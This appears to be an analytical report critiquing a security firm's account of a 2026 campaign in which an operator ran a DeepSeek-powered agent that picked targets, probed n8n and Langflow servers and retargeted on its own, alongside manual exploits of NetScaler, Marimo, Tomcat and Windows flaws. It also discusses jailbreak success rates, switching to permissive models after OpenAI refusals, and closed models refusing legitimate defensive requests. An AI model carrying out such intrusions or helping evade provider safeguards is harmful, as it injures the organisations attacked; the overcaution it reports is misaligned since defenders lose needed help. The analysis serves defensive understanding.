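FOFA listed 647,017 n8n systems worldwide. The agent limited its search to the 25,209 in China, about 4% of the total. It sampled roughly 100 addresses and probed about 40, most of which were unreachable or did not respond. Three were running old versions of n8n. One of these had three forms that the agent could find from the internet, but all three required a login. The agent then scanned more than 50 other Chinese systems in parallel and found no form open to the public. The recovered data ends there, with no n8n system breached.

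Unit 42 calls the last group the "remaining" targets. This group and the first 40 add up to about 100, so it was probably the rest of the sample. If so, the agent touched only about 0.4% of the n8n systems that FOFA listed in China.

Unit 42 thinks the operator let DeepSeek narrow the search to save on AI computing. That would explain why the agent took a sample, but not why it chose China. The operator may have specified the country, or the model may have picked it for reasons not in the published extracts.

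Such a small sample provides little evidence about the other 25,000 systems. If 1% of them, about 250 servers, had been open to the exploit, an attacker who tried 90 at random would have had about a 40% chance of finding none. The agent would have been even more likely to find none because so many of the addresses did not respond.

FOFA's total is also much higher than other counts. In January, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for exposed systems, had found more than 230,000. The *December 22 Advisory* (2025) from the search company Censys lists 103,476 "potentially vulnerable" systems, but that figure includes every version of n8n. For the file-reading flaw, Censys (2026) counted only systems running versions older than the fix and found 26,512. *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026), an analysis for the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, used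 Shodan, a search engine similar to FOFA.

| Source of the count | Date | All n8n systems | Counted as vulnerable to CVE-2026-21858 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FOFA, during the session | May 2026 | 647,017 | No figure |
| Shadowserver | January 2026 | More than 230,000 | More than 105,000, later about 59,500 |
| Censys | December 2025 | 103,476 | No figure |
| Censys | January 2026 | No figure | 26,512 |
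| Shodan, searched by King | January 2026 | More than 70,000 | No figure |

FOFA's figure is nearly three times Shadowserver's and more than six times Censys's. n8n may have gained users between January and May, but a search engine can also list one server more than once or keep listing machines that have gone offline. Most of the systems the agent probed did not respond, which gives some support to the last explanation. n8n's scale, which attracted the agent, was probably smaller than it looked.

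The number of vulnerable systems was also falling before the agent's session. Shadowserver's estimate dropped quickly in January, four months earlier, from more than 105,000 to about 59,500. Better counting may explain part of that drop, but owners were also installing the update.

### Whether the three old versions were vulnerable

Unit 42 says three of the probed systems were running vulnerable versions: 1.18.0, 1.108.2 and 1.117.3. One of these is outside the range of affected versions listed in the official entry for the file-reading flaw.

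| n8n version | CVE-2026-21858, reading files (from 1.65.0, fixed in 1.121.0) | CVE-2025-68613, running commands (from 0.211.0, fixed in 1.120.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.18.0 | Not affected | Affected |
| 1.108.2 | Affected | Affected |
| 1.117.3 | Affected | Affected |

Version 1.18.0 is older than 1.65.0, so a server running it is too old to have the file-reading flaw. It does have the command flaw, but the agent could not exploit that flaw without a login. If the version number is right, the combined exploit could have worked on at most two of the three systems.

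The mistake is easy to make because some early descriptions gave no lower limit. NKI's *n8n Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling sérülékenység* (2026), a notice from Hungary's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces the wording of 8 January, which covers all versions below 1.121.0. MITRE's entry now includes the lower limit, and n8n's advisory gives it too. The model's note mentions only the versions that contain the fixes. Its conclusion that 1.117.3 has both flaws is correct, but a check based only on the fixed versions would wrongly include 1.18.0.

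The number could also be a misprint for 1.118.0, which has both flaws. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* has a misprint of this kind. It gives the fixed version for the command flaw as 1.20.4, while n8n gives it as 1.120.4.

Unit 42 writes that DeepSeek tried to exploit the three targets automatically, but it describes forms on only one. The published extracts do not show what the agent tried on the other two, or whether it ran the full exploit against any of the three.

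### Why the n8n attempt failed

According to n8n's advisory, a server running an old version is at risk from the file-reading flaw only if it has an active workflow that starts with a form and ends by returning a file. The attacker also has to be able to open the form. Many people use n8n for internal jobs that have no form, and those who publish a form can put a login in front of it.

King had pointed this out on 8 January, the day after MITRE published the flaw. Horizon3.ai checked its customers' systems and found none that an attacker could exploit, even among those running vulnerable versions. King concluded that most real installations were unlikely to meet the conditions and that updating n8n was probably not a top priority for busy teams. One published version of the attack used an AI chatbot that could read files. Of the roughly 70,000 n8n systems King found on Shodan, only 76 showed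 n8n's chatbot component.

Horizon3.ai sells a product that tests which flaws an attacker can actually exploit, so it has a commercial reason to say that severity scores are misleading. Its customers may also be more careful than the average n8n user. But the agent's results fit King's account well. Among roughly 90 systems, the agent found one server with forms, and those forms required a login.

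An open form might not have been enough either. King notes that an attacker would still need a way to get the file back from the server, which a standard n8n installation doesn't provide. Unit 42 says targets with "weaker default configurations" would have been susceptible. This is doubtful for n8n, because the owner has to build the risky workflow. It is more plausible for Langflow, where attackers had already broken into other servers through the same flaw.

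### The quality of the agent's decisions

The agent's best decision was to stop attacking Langflow. It worked out why the exploit had failed, judged that the other servers on the list were unlikely to be better targets, and looked for another flaw. A typical automated script written for Langflow would have finished its list and stopped. The agent's reading of the n8n version numbers was also sound, though incomplete.

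But the agent did not apply the lesson of the first failure when it made its second choice. The Langflow attempt had failed because of how the server was set up, which neither a severity score nor a count of systems can show. The agent then chose n8n mainly for its severity score, its popularity and the number of systems online. Unit 42 says that DeepSeek also considered how exploitable each candidate was, but the published note contains nothing about the settings a target would need for the attack to work. The note lists n8n's similarity to Langflow as a point in its favour.

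The agent went back to the exploit code only after it had found forms that required a login. The code showed that the attack needed a form open to anyone, so the agent moved on to other targets. It had downloaded the code before it started probing, and n8n had publicly described the conditions for the attack in January. An experienced attacker would probably have read both first and might have dropped n8n without contacting any servers.

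The agent had been checking for forms from the start of the n8n attempt, so by noticing the problem late it lost only the time it spent on one server. Choosing n8n was the bigger mistake, because the agent spent the rest of the recovered session on an attack that few servers were set up to allow.

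## The attacks run by hand and the harm they did

The operator had more success without the agent. They used FOFA searches, their own scanning scripts and published flaws to take data through Citrix NetScaler and run commands on servers that hosted Marimo, a data analysis program. Their attempts on Apache Tomcat and Windows VPN servers had no confirmed success. Unit 42 does not date any of these attacks.

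| Product and flaw | Disclosed in 2026 | Added to CISA's list of exploited flaws | Result for the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citrix NetScaler, CVE-2026-3055 | 23 March | 30 March | Data from three organisations |
| Marimo, CVE-2026-39987 | 9 April | 23 April | Commands run on 11 systems |
| Apache Tomcat, CVE-2026-34486 | 9 April | 4 August | Attempts on nine servers, no confirmed success |
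| Windows VPN service, CVE-2026-33824 | 14 April | 18 August | Attempts on three servers, no confirmed success |
| Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS, CVE-2026-0300 | 6 May | By 7 May | Unusable code, apparently never run |

All five flaws are now in CISA's catalogue, but CISA added the Tomcat and Windows flaws only after Unit 42 published its report on 30 July. An organisation that patched only what was in the catalogue would have left both unpatched while the operator was attacking them.

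### Data from three NetScaler systems

NetScaler controls access to an organisation's applications. An employee working from home, for example, might log in to NetScaler to reach the email and payroll systems.

Citrix's *NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway Security Bulletin for CVE-2026-3055 and CVE-2026-4368* describes the flaw as a memory overread. NetScaler does not properly check some of the data it receives, so an outsider without a login can make it send back parts of its working memory that should stay private. The flaw affects only systems that customers run themselves and that handle single sign-on, where one login opens several services. Citrix found the flaw in its own security reviews and released fixes the same day it disclosed the problem.

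Attackers were using the flaw within about a week, according to the security company watchTowr. Its chief executive compared the flaw in The Record to two earlier ones in NetScaler, CitrixBleed and Citrix Bleed Two. CISA gave US federal agencies three days to deal with it, according to NIST's record of the flaw. If the operator was attacking NetScaler around the time of the agent's session in May, the victims had had more than six weeks to install the fix.

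### Why the operator looked for session cookies

A system's working memory holds whatever it has handled recently, much of it useless to an attacker. Unit 42 found that the operator searched the stolen data for NetScaler session cookies.

When someone logs in to a website, the server gives their browser a long code called a session cookie. The browser sends the code back with every later request, so the user doesn't have to enter a password for each page. The server usually treats anyone who sends a valid code as the logged-in user, so an attacker who copies the cookie can take over the session without knowing the password. Two-factor authentication often doesn't help, because the real user has already completed that check. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* warns that the flaw can expose users' login details and session tokens, which do the same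 job as these cookies.

Unit 42 takes the search as a sign that the operator meant to take over sessions, but does not report that the operator found a working cookie or used one to get further. Andy Piazza told IT Brew that the operator got "some basic memory leak" and reached the perimeter of a couple of organisations, which also suggests limited harm. But an organisation whose memory data leaked cannot easily tell what was in it, so it has to assume that the attacker has some cookies or passwords.

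The only victim whose country Unit 42 names is a government body in Malaysia. The operator attacked it repeatedly, trying to get as much data as possible. Unit 42 does not identify the body or say what it lost. It was probably one of the three NetScaler victims, since Unit 42 discusses it right after those thefts. Repeated attacks make sense with this kind of flaw because the contents of a system's memory change as people use it, so a later attempt can pick up the cookie of someone who has just logged in.

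### Commands on 11 Marimo systems

Marimo is a free program for making notebooks, documents that combine Python code with its results. An analyst might load a year's sales figures, write a few lines of code and see a chart appear underneath. Marimo also includes a command line for the machine it runs on.

In versions before 0.23.0, Marimo did not check whether someone connecting to that command line had logged in, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-39987 Detail*. It did check logins on similar connections. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore run commands on it without an account.

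This gives an attacker much more control than the NetScaler flaw does, because someone with a command line can choose which files to copy, install software, and look for passwords to databases and other systems. Unit 42 confirms that the operator ran commands on 11 Marimo systems but does not say what the commands did. They may have been harmless tests of whether the attack worked, or they may have copied everything on the machines. One organisation can run several notebook servers, so there may have been fewer than 11 victims.

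The Marimo attacks may also be linked to the agent. The operator's custom web-terminal skill for Hermes Agent targeted the same kind of flaw that Marimo had. Unit 42 does not connect the two and classes the Marimo attacks as manual. The operator may have written the skill after succeeding by hand, so that the agent could repeat the attack. If so, the skill would be the best evidence for Unit 42's claim that the operator built the system to reuse successful procedures. The operator could equally have written the skill first, or for some other product.

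### Attempts on Tomcat and Windows

The operator attacked both Tomcat and Windows by trying to make the target connect to a machine they controlled and accept commands from it, a technique known as a reverse shell. Unit 42 describes only attempts and includes neither product among the confirmed successes, although it lists both under "active exploitation".

Tomcat runs web applications written in Java. A busy website can use a cluster of Tomcat servers that share information about its users, with optional encryption for the messages between them. Thomas (2026), in *CVE-2026-34486*, announced for Apache that its fix for an earlier flaw had made it possible to bypass this encryption. The problem affects only versions 9.0.116, 10.1.53 and 11.0.20. These were the latest updates at the time, so servers that had not yet installed them had only the earlier flaw.

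Official descriptions of the flaw are milder than the account from StrigaAI, the company that found it. Apache classes it as missing encryption, and CSA Singapore's *Missing Encryption Vulnerability in Apache Tomcat* (2026) warns that sensitive data could travel between servers unprotected. StrigaAI says the flaw lets an outsider run code on every server in the cluster, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Tomcat Vulnerabilities*. The operator was evidently counting on being able to run code, because exposed data alone would not have given them a command line. If StrigaAI is right, the severity score of 7.5 understates the danger to servers that use the feature.

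An attack on Tomcat could only work if the server ran one of three versions, used the optional encryption and accepted cluster messages from outside. Unit 42 does not say why the nine attempts produced no confirmed result, but few servers are likely to meet all three conditions.

Another attacker, who was Chinese, also used the Tomcat flaw in attacks involving malware called Snowlight, according to a warning from the security company SOCRadar that SecurityWeek mentions. It is not clear which attacks led CISA to add the flaw to its catalogue. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*, correctly lists the operator's Tomcat attempts as manual, but SecurityWeek makes them sound like the agent's work by linking them to an "AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign". CISA added a Langflow flaw on the same day, but ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited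 Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives its number as CVE-2026-9198, so it is not the one the agent tried.

The flaw is in the Windows component that sets up encrypted connections for VPNs, which people use to reach their employer's network from outside. Microsoft's *Windows Internet Key Exchange (IKE) Service Extensions Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) says an attacker could run code on a vulnerable machine without logging in, by sending it specially made network traffic. In April Microsoft scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity but rated exploitation "less likely" and knew of no attacks.

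The operator was trying to exploit CVE-2026-33824 by late July at the latest. When CISA (2026) added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in August, it cited evidence of active exploitation but did not say who was responsible. It again gave federal agencies three days to address the flaw, with a deadline of 21 August, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-33824 Detail*.

### The unused firewall code

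The flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls could have been the most valuable of the five. The company's *CVE-2026-0300 PAN-OS* says it lets an attacker run code with full administrator rights without logging in. An attacker who controls a firewall may be able to see or redirect the traffic that passes through it. The flaw is in a login portal that links network addresses to usernames. Rapid7 notes that this feature is off by default.

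CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in PAN-OS* (2026) reported on 6 May that Palo Alto Networks had seen limited exploitation of this flaw and that patches were not yet available. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS*, reported the next day that CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue.

Nothing connects the operator to those attacks. The published code they had copied contained placeholders where a working exploit would need real values, and Unit 42 found no sign that they had tried to complete it. Unit 42 still lists the flaw among the seven vulnerabilities for which it says the operator kept "active exploit tooling", even though the copied code could not work.

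### How many targets and victims

Unit 42 says that the operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets, which includes both the agent's attempts and the manual ones. It does not give separate totals. The figures elsewhere in its report account for fewer than half:

- 84 Langflow servers on the agent's list
- about 90 n8n servers that the agent probed or scanned
- 26 systems in the manual attacks, made up of three NetScaler, 11 Marimo, nine Tomcat and three Windows systems.

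That makes about 200. The other 260 or so may include failed attacks on NetScaler and Marimo, since Unit 42 reports only the successful ones. They may also include targets from agent sessions that Unit 42 does not describe. The total probably excludes the machines in the file that the operator deleted, because Unit 42 does not know how many there were.

The total may also include servers that the agent only scanned, which would not count as attempted exploitation under CISA's definition. The 14 confirmed successes are about 3% of 460, but that figure is a poor measure of either method's success rate because the agent had no confirmed successes and the number of manual attempts is unknown.

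Unit 42 probably corrected its count of successes from three to 14 within about a day of The Hacker News pointing out the contradiction on 31 July. A 1 August copy of Unit 42's report already confirms the attacks on both NetScaler and Marimo. IT Brew still gave the total as three on 6 August, probably because it relied on the earlier version.

The wording of the 1 August copy also suggests that Unit 42 corrected its report. Just after confirming the attacks on both products, Unit 42 refers to "the three successful exploitations" and describes only the NetScaler thefts. That phrase would fit an earlier version with only three successes, so Unit 42 may have added the Marimo figure to one paragraph without updating the next. This is an inference, since Unit 42 does not appear to have announced a correction.

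Unit 42's detailed table links the agent to only two of the seven sets of flaws, while its opening summary links the agent to all seven. The table is more reliable because it matches both the log and the separate description of the manual attacks. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent had stolen the NetScaler data.

### Advice for defenders

Installing the software makers' updates would have blocked all four kinds of manual attack. The Hacker News advises organisations to update Langflow, n8n and Marimo, as well as any NetScaler systems that they manage themselves and use for single sign-on. The fixed versions of Tomcat are 9.0.117, 10.1.54 and 11.0.21.

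The Hacker News also recommends removing unnecessary public access to workflow and notebook programs. A Marimo server that only a company's analysts use doesn't need to accept connections from the whole internet. If it is reachable only from the company's network, a search engine like FOFA is unlikely to list it, and an outsider can't connect to it even if it has a serious flaw.

Limiting access also helps when an organisation can't update immediately. Microsoft suggests blocking VPN setup traffic to machines that don't need it and accepting it only from known addresses on those that do, but says this workaround does not replace the update. Palo Alto Networks says that restricting its login portal to trusted internal addresses greatly reduces the risk.

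The NetScaler update stops further leaks, but a cookie an attacker has already stolen can keep working until the session ends. Administrators therefore need to end all open sessions after updating, which forces everyone to log in again and makes the old cookies useless. They should also change any passwords that may have been in the leaked memory.

Organisations also need to check whether someone broke in before they updated. An attacker with a command line on a Marimo server could have created another way in that would remain after the update. CISA's current rules specify when federal agencies must make such checks, and CSA Singapore advises owners of affected Tomcat clusters to look for signs of unauthorised access.

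Piazza told IT Brew that companies should put a filter around the AI systems they run, allowing only the commands and responses they expect. Many companies protect their websites in a similar way, with a filter called a web application firewall, and don't rely on the site to protect itself. Piazza also said that companies need a better idea of what AI software they have, since they can't secure a system they don't know about.

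A filter that blocked unexpected file servers would not have protected the NetScaler or Marimo victims, because the operator was attacking ordinary software flaws. It would stop the kind of mistake that exposed the operator's files, which a company's own agent could also make with customer records.

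## Why the operator used DeepSeek

Unit 42 thinks the operator tried American models, likely ran into their safeguards, and likely chose DeepSeek because it was "the most permissive model". OpenAI's account of refused requests gives this explanation some support. But the operator's files show no refusal by any other company's model, and the operator had other reasons to prefer DeepSeek, such as its price.

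### Traces of the other AI tools

Besides Hermes Agent, the operator had set up three AI coding tools:

| Tool | Models | Connection | Traces of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | Through a proxy | Ten entries in three sessions |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | Through a proxy | Exploit folders marked as trusted, no conversations |
| Qwen Code | Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax | Direct | Two sessions |

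The ten Claude Code entries are model checks, connection tests and one request to install a software package. In these entries, the operator didn't ask Claude to attack anything, so Claude had nothing to refuse. The operator may have expected refusals, but the entries would look the same if the operator had found Claude too expensive or had trouble connecting.

The evidence about OpenAI is stronger. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. The user kept trying, and OpenAI's safety systems flagged the account and disabled it before Unit 42 shared its findings.

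OpenAI has not said when it refused the requests, what they were, or how it linked the account to the campaign. The refusals can explain the choice of DeepSeek only if they came before 7 May, when the operator was already running attacks through it. They also don't show that OpenAI's models were useless to the operator, because a model can refuse one request and answer the next. The missing Codex conversations could contain both refusals and answers.

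Qwen Code gave the operator access to four families of Chinese models, which Unit 42 takes as a sign that the operator was comparing available models. Unit 42 reports no refusals from any of them, and the files don't show that the operator rejected them for being too strict.

Some summaries present Unit 42's tentative explanation as fact. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, states in its AI-generated summary that "Western AI platforms" refused the operator's offensive tasks. Only OpenAI is known to have refused any of them.

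### Tests of DeepSeek's safeguards

DeepSeek had a reputation for weak safeguards before this case. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published tests of three DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to stop a model from refusing), the most secure of the three, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

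The test closest to the operator's situation came out on 11 May 2026, four days after the recovered session. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined V4-Pro for the research group FAR.AI. The researchers used DeepSeek's own service, as the operator did, and asked for help with cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. V4-Pro blocked every harmful request made directly, but between 98% and 100% of jailbreak attempts succeeded in each subject area.

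The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that, in tests by the company Neo Research, a three-year-old jailbreak worked on V4-Pro but not on two Chinese rivals, Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6. The operator had models from both rival families available, though Unit 42 does not give the versions.

The operator may not have needed a jailbreak. Much of what the agent did in May, such as counting servers, downloading published code and checking version numbers, resembles ordinary security work. A model that refuses to help break into a bank might still check whether a server is running an old version of n8n.

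*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on technical requests of this kind. It gave each model three separate jobs for each of 430 vulnerable programs, drawn from real flaws and hacking contests: find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a full exploit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused only 5 of the 1,290 jobs. Five of the seven closed models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit.

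The strict models also turned away defenders. Some of the seven closed models refused more than half of the requests the researchers classed as safe. Saebo and colleagues also report that when the AI company Hugging Face was responding to an attack on its own systems in July 2026, leading closed models refused to help with the defence, so the company switched to open ones. Preferring a permissive model is therefore not in itself a sign of criminal intent.

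The operator may have faced a smaller gap in May than the one in this test, which dates from November. Two of the earlier American models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, completed 21.6% and 41.4% of the risky jobs that the researchers could check. The operator had GPT-5.4, which is older than both GPT model families in the test.

The comparison also depends on who hosted each model. The providers' filters, not the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Saebo and colleagues ran DeepSeek through another company's service, so their result does not show what filters DeepSeek applies on its own service. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on a set of models built for security work, warns that such comparisons are uneven for this reason. Its researchers could not finish testing Claude Fable 5 because their repeated harmful requests quickly got the account suspended.

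The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also used outside hosts for its tests in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and attacking websites. V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a finished program functions, but the refusals did little to hinder the tests.

### Whether DeepSeek was the most permissive choice

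These results show that DeepSeek was permissive, but Unit 42 makes the stronger claim that it is the most permissive model, and comparisons with other Chinese models are mixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a test of four models working as agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully refused 58.8% of 194 direct malicious requests, compared with 71.6% for GLM-5.2 and 69.6% for Kimi K3, so DeepSeek was the most permissive of these three.

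The difference disappears on technical work. GLM 5.3 refused nothing in the tests by Saebo and colleagues, which makes it slightly more permissive than DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the wording matters. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 questions that had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of the ten exploit-development jobs that lacked the malicious framing. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits either.

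GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after the recovered session in early May, so the operator could not have chosen them then. The operator's set-up included the older GLM-5, which none of these tests covers. Still, the tests give no reason to think that someone doing this kind of technical work had to choose DeepSeek over its Chinese rivals to avoid refusals.

### Price, capability, access and habit

Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". He said that hackers also want Western models but have to work much harder to get past their safeguards. TeamT5's researchers said that DeepSeek is also cheap to run and easy to customise. Bloomberg's story appeared on 25 August, according to the copy in Deccan Chronicle, *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers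 Say* (2026).

TeamT5 did not examine this operator. Its examples are mostly hackers linked to the Chinese government, while Unit 42's researchers believe the operator worked alone. But some of the work is similar. NDTV reports that a group called Teleboyi used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains, and that another, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploits.

The same story shows that safeguards don't keep every Chinese hacker away from American models. A group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and the small company whose screenshots researchers found on a shared drive asked ChatGPT for help attacking a Western think tank. The operator could perhaps have used an American model too, but that would have taken more effort than using DeepSeek.

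Price is a strong rival explanation. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as V4-Pro ($12.50 per task versus $0.28). Price also distinguishes DeepSeek from other Chinese models more clearly than permissiveness does. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network would cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, for the same amount of text. TeamT5's researchers think Kimi K3 is too expensive for hackers to run.

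V4-Pro cost more at the time of the session than it did in early July. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI used DeepSeek's prices of $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, four times what DeepSeek charged in early July. At those prices, a session that sent 10 million tokens and received 100,000 would have cost about $17.75 before any discount for repeated text. That discount greatly lowers the cost of running an agent, because each request repeats the conversation so far. DeepSeek charged less than two cents per million tokens for repeated input.

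A cheap American model was also available. CAISI rated OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini about as capable as V4-Pro and compared their costs on seven sets of problems. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. An operator who cared only about price and ability could reasonably have picked either. This gives some support to Unit 42's view that safeguards played a part, though the difficulty of using American services from China could also have been the deciding factor.

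The operator may have chosen DeepSeek over other Chinese models because it was more capable. CAISI called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. On hard problems from hacking contests, CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score at 32%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. An operator choosing purely on hacking ability would have used an American model. But the work in the recovered session was simpler than these problems because other people had already written the exploits.

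DeepSeek was also easier to access because it needed no proxy. The operator reached Claude Code and Codex through a proxy, which made the operator harder to trace and may also have helped them get around restrictions on users in China. Anthropic, for example, blocks companies under Chinese control. A proxy can fail or add to the cost, and nearly everything the operator did in Claude Code was to check that the connection worked.

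Language probably mattered less. A Chinese speaker might prefer a Chinese company's product and documentation, but American models can also process Chinese, as can the four other model families the operator had set up.

Habit is a more convincing explanation. The operator's alert service, 1DayNews, uses DeepSeek to pick out exploitable flaws, and the FOFA connector uses it to translate searches. Someone who already had a working DeepSeek account could easily have connected the agent to it. But Unit 42 does not date either tool, so the operator may have adopted DeepSeek for both tools and the agent at about the same time.

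Price and habit therefore explain the operator's choice of DeepSeek over other Chinese models better than permissiveness does. Permissiveness, which is Unit 42's explanation, is a more convincing reason for choosing DeepSeek over American models, particularly OpenAI's, which probably refused some of the operator's requests.

### DeepSeek's power to monitor and ban the operator

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the models privately. DeepSeek then sees none of the requests and has no account to close. AISI points out that a developer cannot withdraw weights once they are released, because copies remain in circulation, and that people who have the weights can often remove a model's trained refusals.

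The operator's agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's own servers, so the company had the chance to notice the attacks and stop them. The company probably also received the operator's original instruction, since it was part of the conversation sent with each request.

Running the model privately would have hidden all of this, but it would have been expensive. CAISI tested V4-Pro on H200 and B200 chips, which are built for data centres. Paying DeepSeek a few dollars per session was far more practical for one person. The operator took no known steps to hide from DeepSeek, although they had tried to hide from OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps they did not expect DeepSeek to object, or perhaps they used the proxy mainly to get access.

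DeepSeek's rules gave it grounds to act. The English version of its terms of use, last updated on 27 March (DeepSeek, 2026), forbids illegal network intrusion, including unauthorised access to servers and unauthorised scanning for vulnerabilities. That rule might cover only attacks on DeepSeek, because it appears in a clause about protecting the company's own services. But another clause bans any illegal use, which would cover attacks on other people's servers.

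The terms also let DeepSeek review users' behaviour by technical means, close accounts and report suspected crimes to the authorities. People who connect their own software to DeepSeek must accept further terms, last updated in January 2025, which allow the company to suspend or close an account without warning (DeepSeek, 2025).

In the same document, DeepSeek describes its service as "neutral, basic model technology" that cannot determine what people use it for. It says that whoever builds an application on the model has to supervise the application's users. This makes some sense for a company that offers a chatbot to its customers, since the company can watch for abuse. But the operator was both the builder and the only known user, so only DeepSeek was in a position to supervise them.

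No public evidence shows whether DeepSeek noticed the attacks, refused any requests or closed the account, and the company has not commented. Unit 42 mentions no refusals in the recovered session. OpenAI's ban shows that a provider can detect this kind of activity from its own records, but the requests OpenAI saw may have been more openly malicious than those the agent sent to DeepSeek.

A ban by DeepSeek might only have delayed the operator. Other companies also host DeepSeek's models, and Hermes Agent works with any compatible service. The operator also had four other families of Chinese models ready to use in Qwen Code.

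## How autonomous the attack was, compared with other cases

As far as anyone can tell from the log, the agent worked alone after the first message. It did not break into any systems. Unit 42 draws large conclusions from the agent's independence, and some go further than a failed session can support.

### Whether the attack was "end-to-end"

Unit 42 admits that the campaign had limited impact but says it confirms a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". An attacker normally has to find targets, choose a flaw, get an exploit and launch it. If the exploit works, the attacker looks around the system, tries to gain more access, and takes or damages something. The agent attempted attacks on both products but never got into a system, so it didn't reach the later steps.

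"End-to-end" is therefore accurate only if an attempt counts as a complete attack. The log does support a narrower description in Unit 42's conclusion, that attackers are working on agents that "discover, assess, pivot and retarget without human intervention". Unit 42 also reports there that the agent did not achieve "full compromise" of any target. Its account of the session doesn't include any partial success either, although the word "full" could suggest one.

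*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, separates independence from success. Its scale of autonomy has six levels, from A0 to A5. At A3, an agent plans and runs a task, but a person sets up each target or helps when the agent gets stuck. At A4, the agent completes the task on a given target without help. At A5, it also chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods. An agent reaches a level only if most of its results are correct.

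The scale covers finding, proving and fixing flaws, so it does not strictly apply to break-ins. If it is applied loosely to the May session, the agent showed A5 behaviour by picking its own targets and recovering from a dead end, although it did so in a single session. But none of its attacks worked, so as an attacker it would not qualify for any level.

### "Hundreds of hours" of work in minutes

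Unit 42 also says that the system did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but it gives no calculation to support this, and the numbers in its report make the claim hard to believe.

The agent had a list of 84 Langflow servers, probed about 40 n8n systems and scanned another 50 or so, about 174 in total. At five minutes each, a person could check them all in 14.5 hours. The checks would take 200 hours only if the person spent 69 minutes on each server, mostly finding out which version of a program it runs. The agent also counted the systems online for ten product families and looked through published exploits. Allowing two full working days for that brings the total to about 30 hours.

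The agent got the total of 25,209 Chinese n8n systems from a FOFA search, and a person running the same search would have got it just as quickly. Unit 42 may have been thinking of the time needed to check every system, which would be 420 hours at one minute each, but the agent did not check them.

Attackers and security testers have automated server checks for years, so checking by hand is also the wrong comparison. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) names long-established programs that scan for flaws and deliver exploits from fixed scripts. Even in the May session, an ordinary script checked the Langflow servers.

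The agent saved the hacker the thinking between scans, which might take a skilled person an afternoon. That is still a useful saving, particularly for someone who can leave several agents running overnight.

The "minutes" are uncertain too, because Unit 42 does not give the session's start and end times. Unit 42 also overstates its evidence when it says the system was "managing its own compute resources." A few lines earlier, it says only that the agent likely used a small sample to save computing power. The model's published notes don't give this reason, and a person faced with 25,000 addresses would probably have started with a sample as well.

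Unit 42 says AI let the operator "dramatically increase the speed and scale of their campaigns". But it has no figures for how fast the operator worked before using AI, and every confirmed success came from attacks the operator ran by hand.

### How narrow the failure was

Unit 42 argues that the attack failed narrowly because only the servers' settings stopped the agent, and weaker settings would have let it in. The same is true of almost any failed attack on an unpatched server, so it doesn't show that this one came close to succeeding.

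The agent found no way into any of about 90 n8n systems, but other servers in China may still have been exploitable. If more than 3.3% of the Chinese systems had been open to the exploit, a random sample of 90 would have included at least one of them more than 95% of the time. The session is therefore compatible with any share from zero to about 3.3%, or between zero and about 800 servers. The upper limit should be higher, since many of the 90 never responded.

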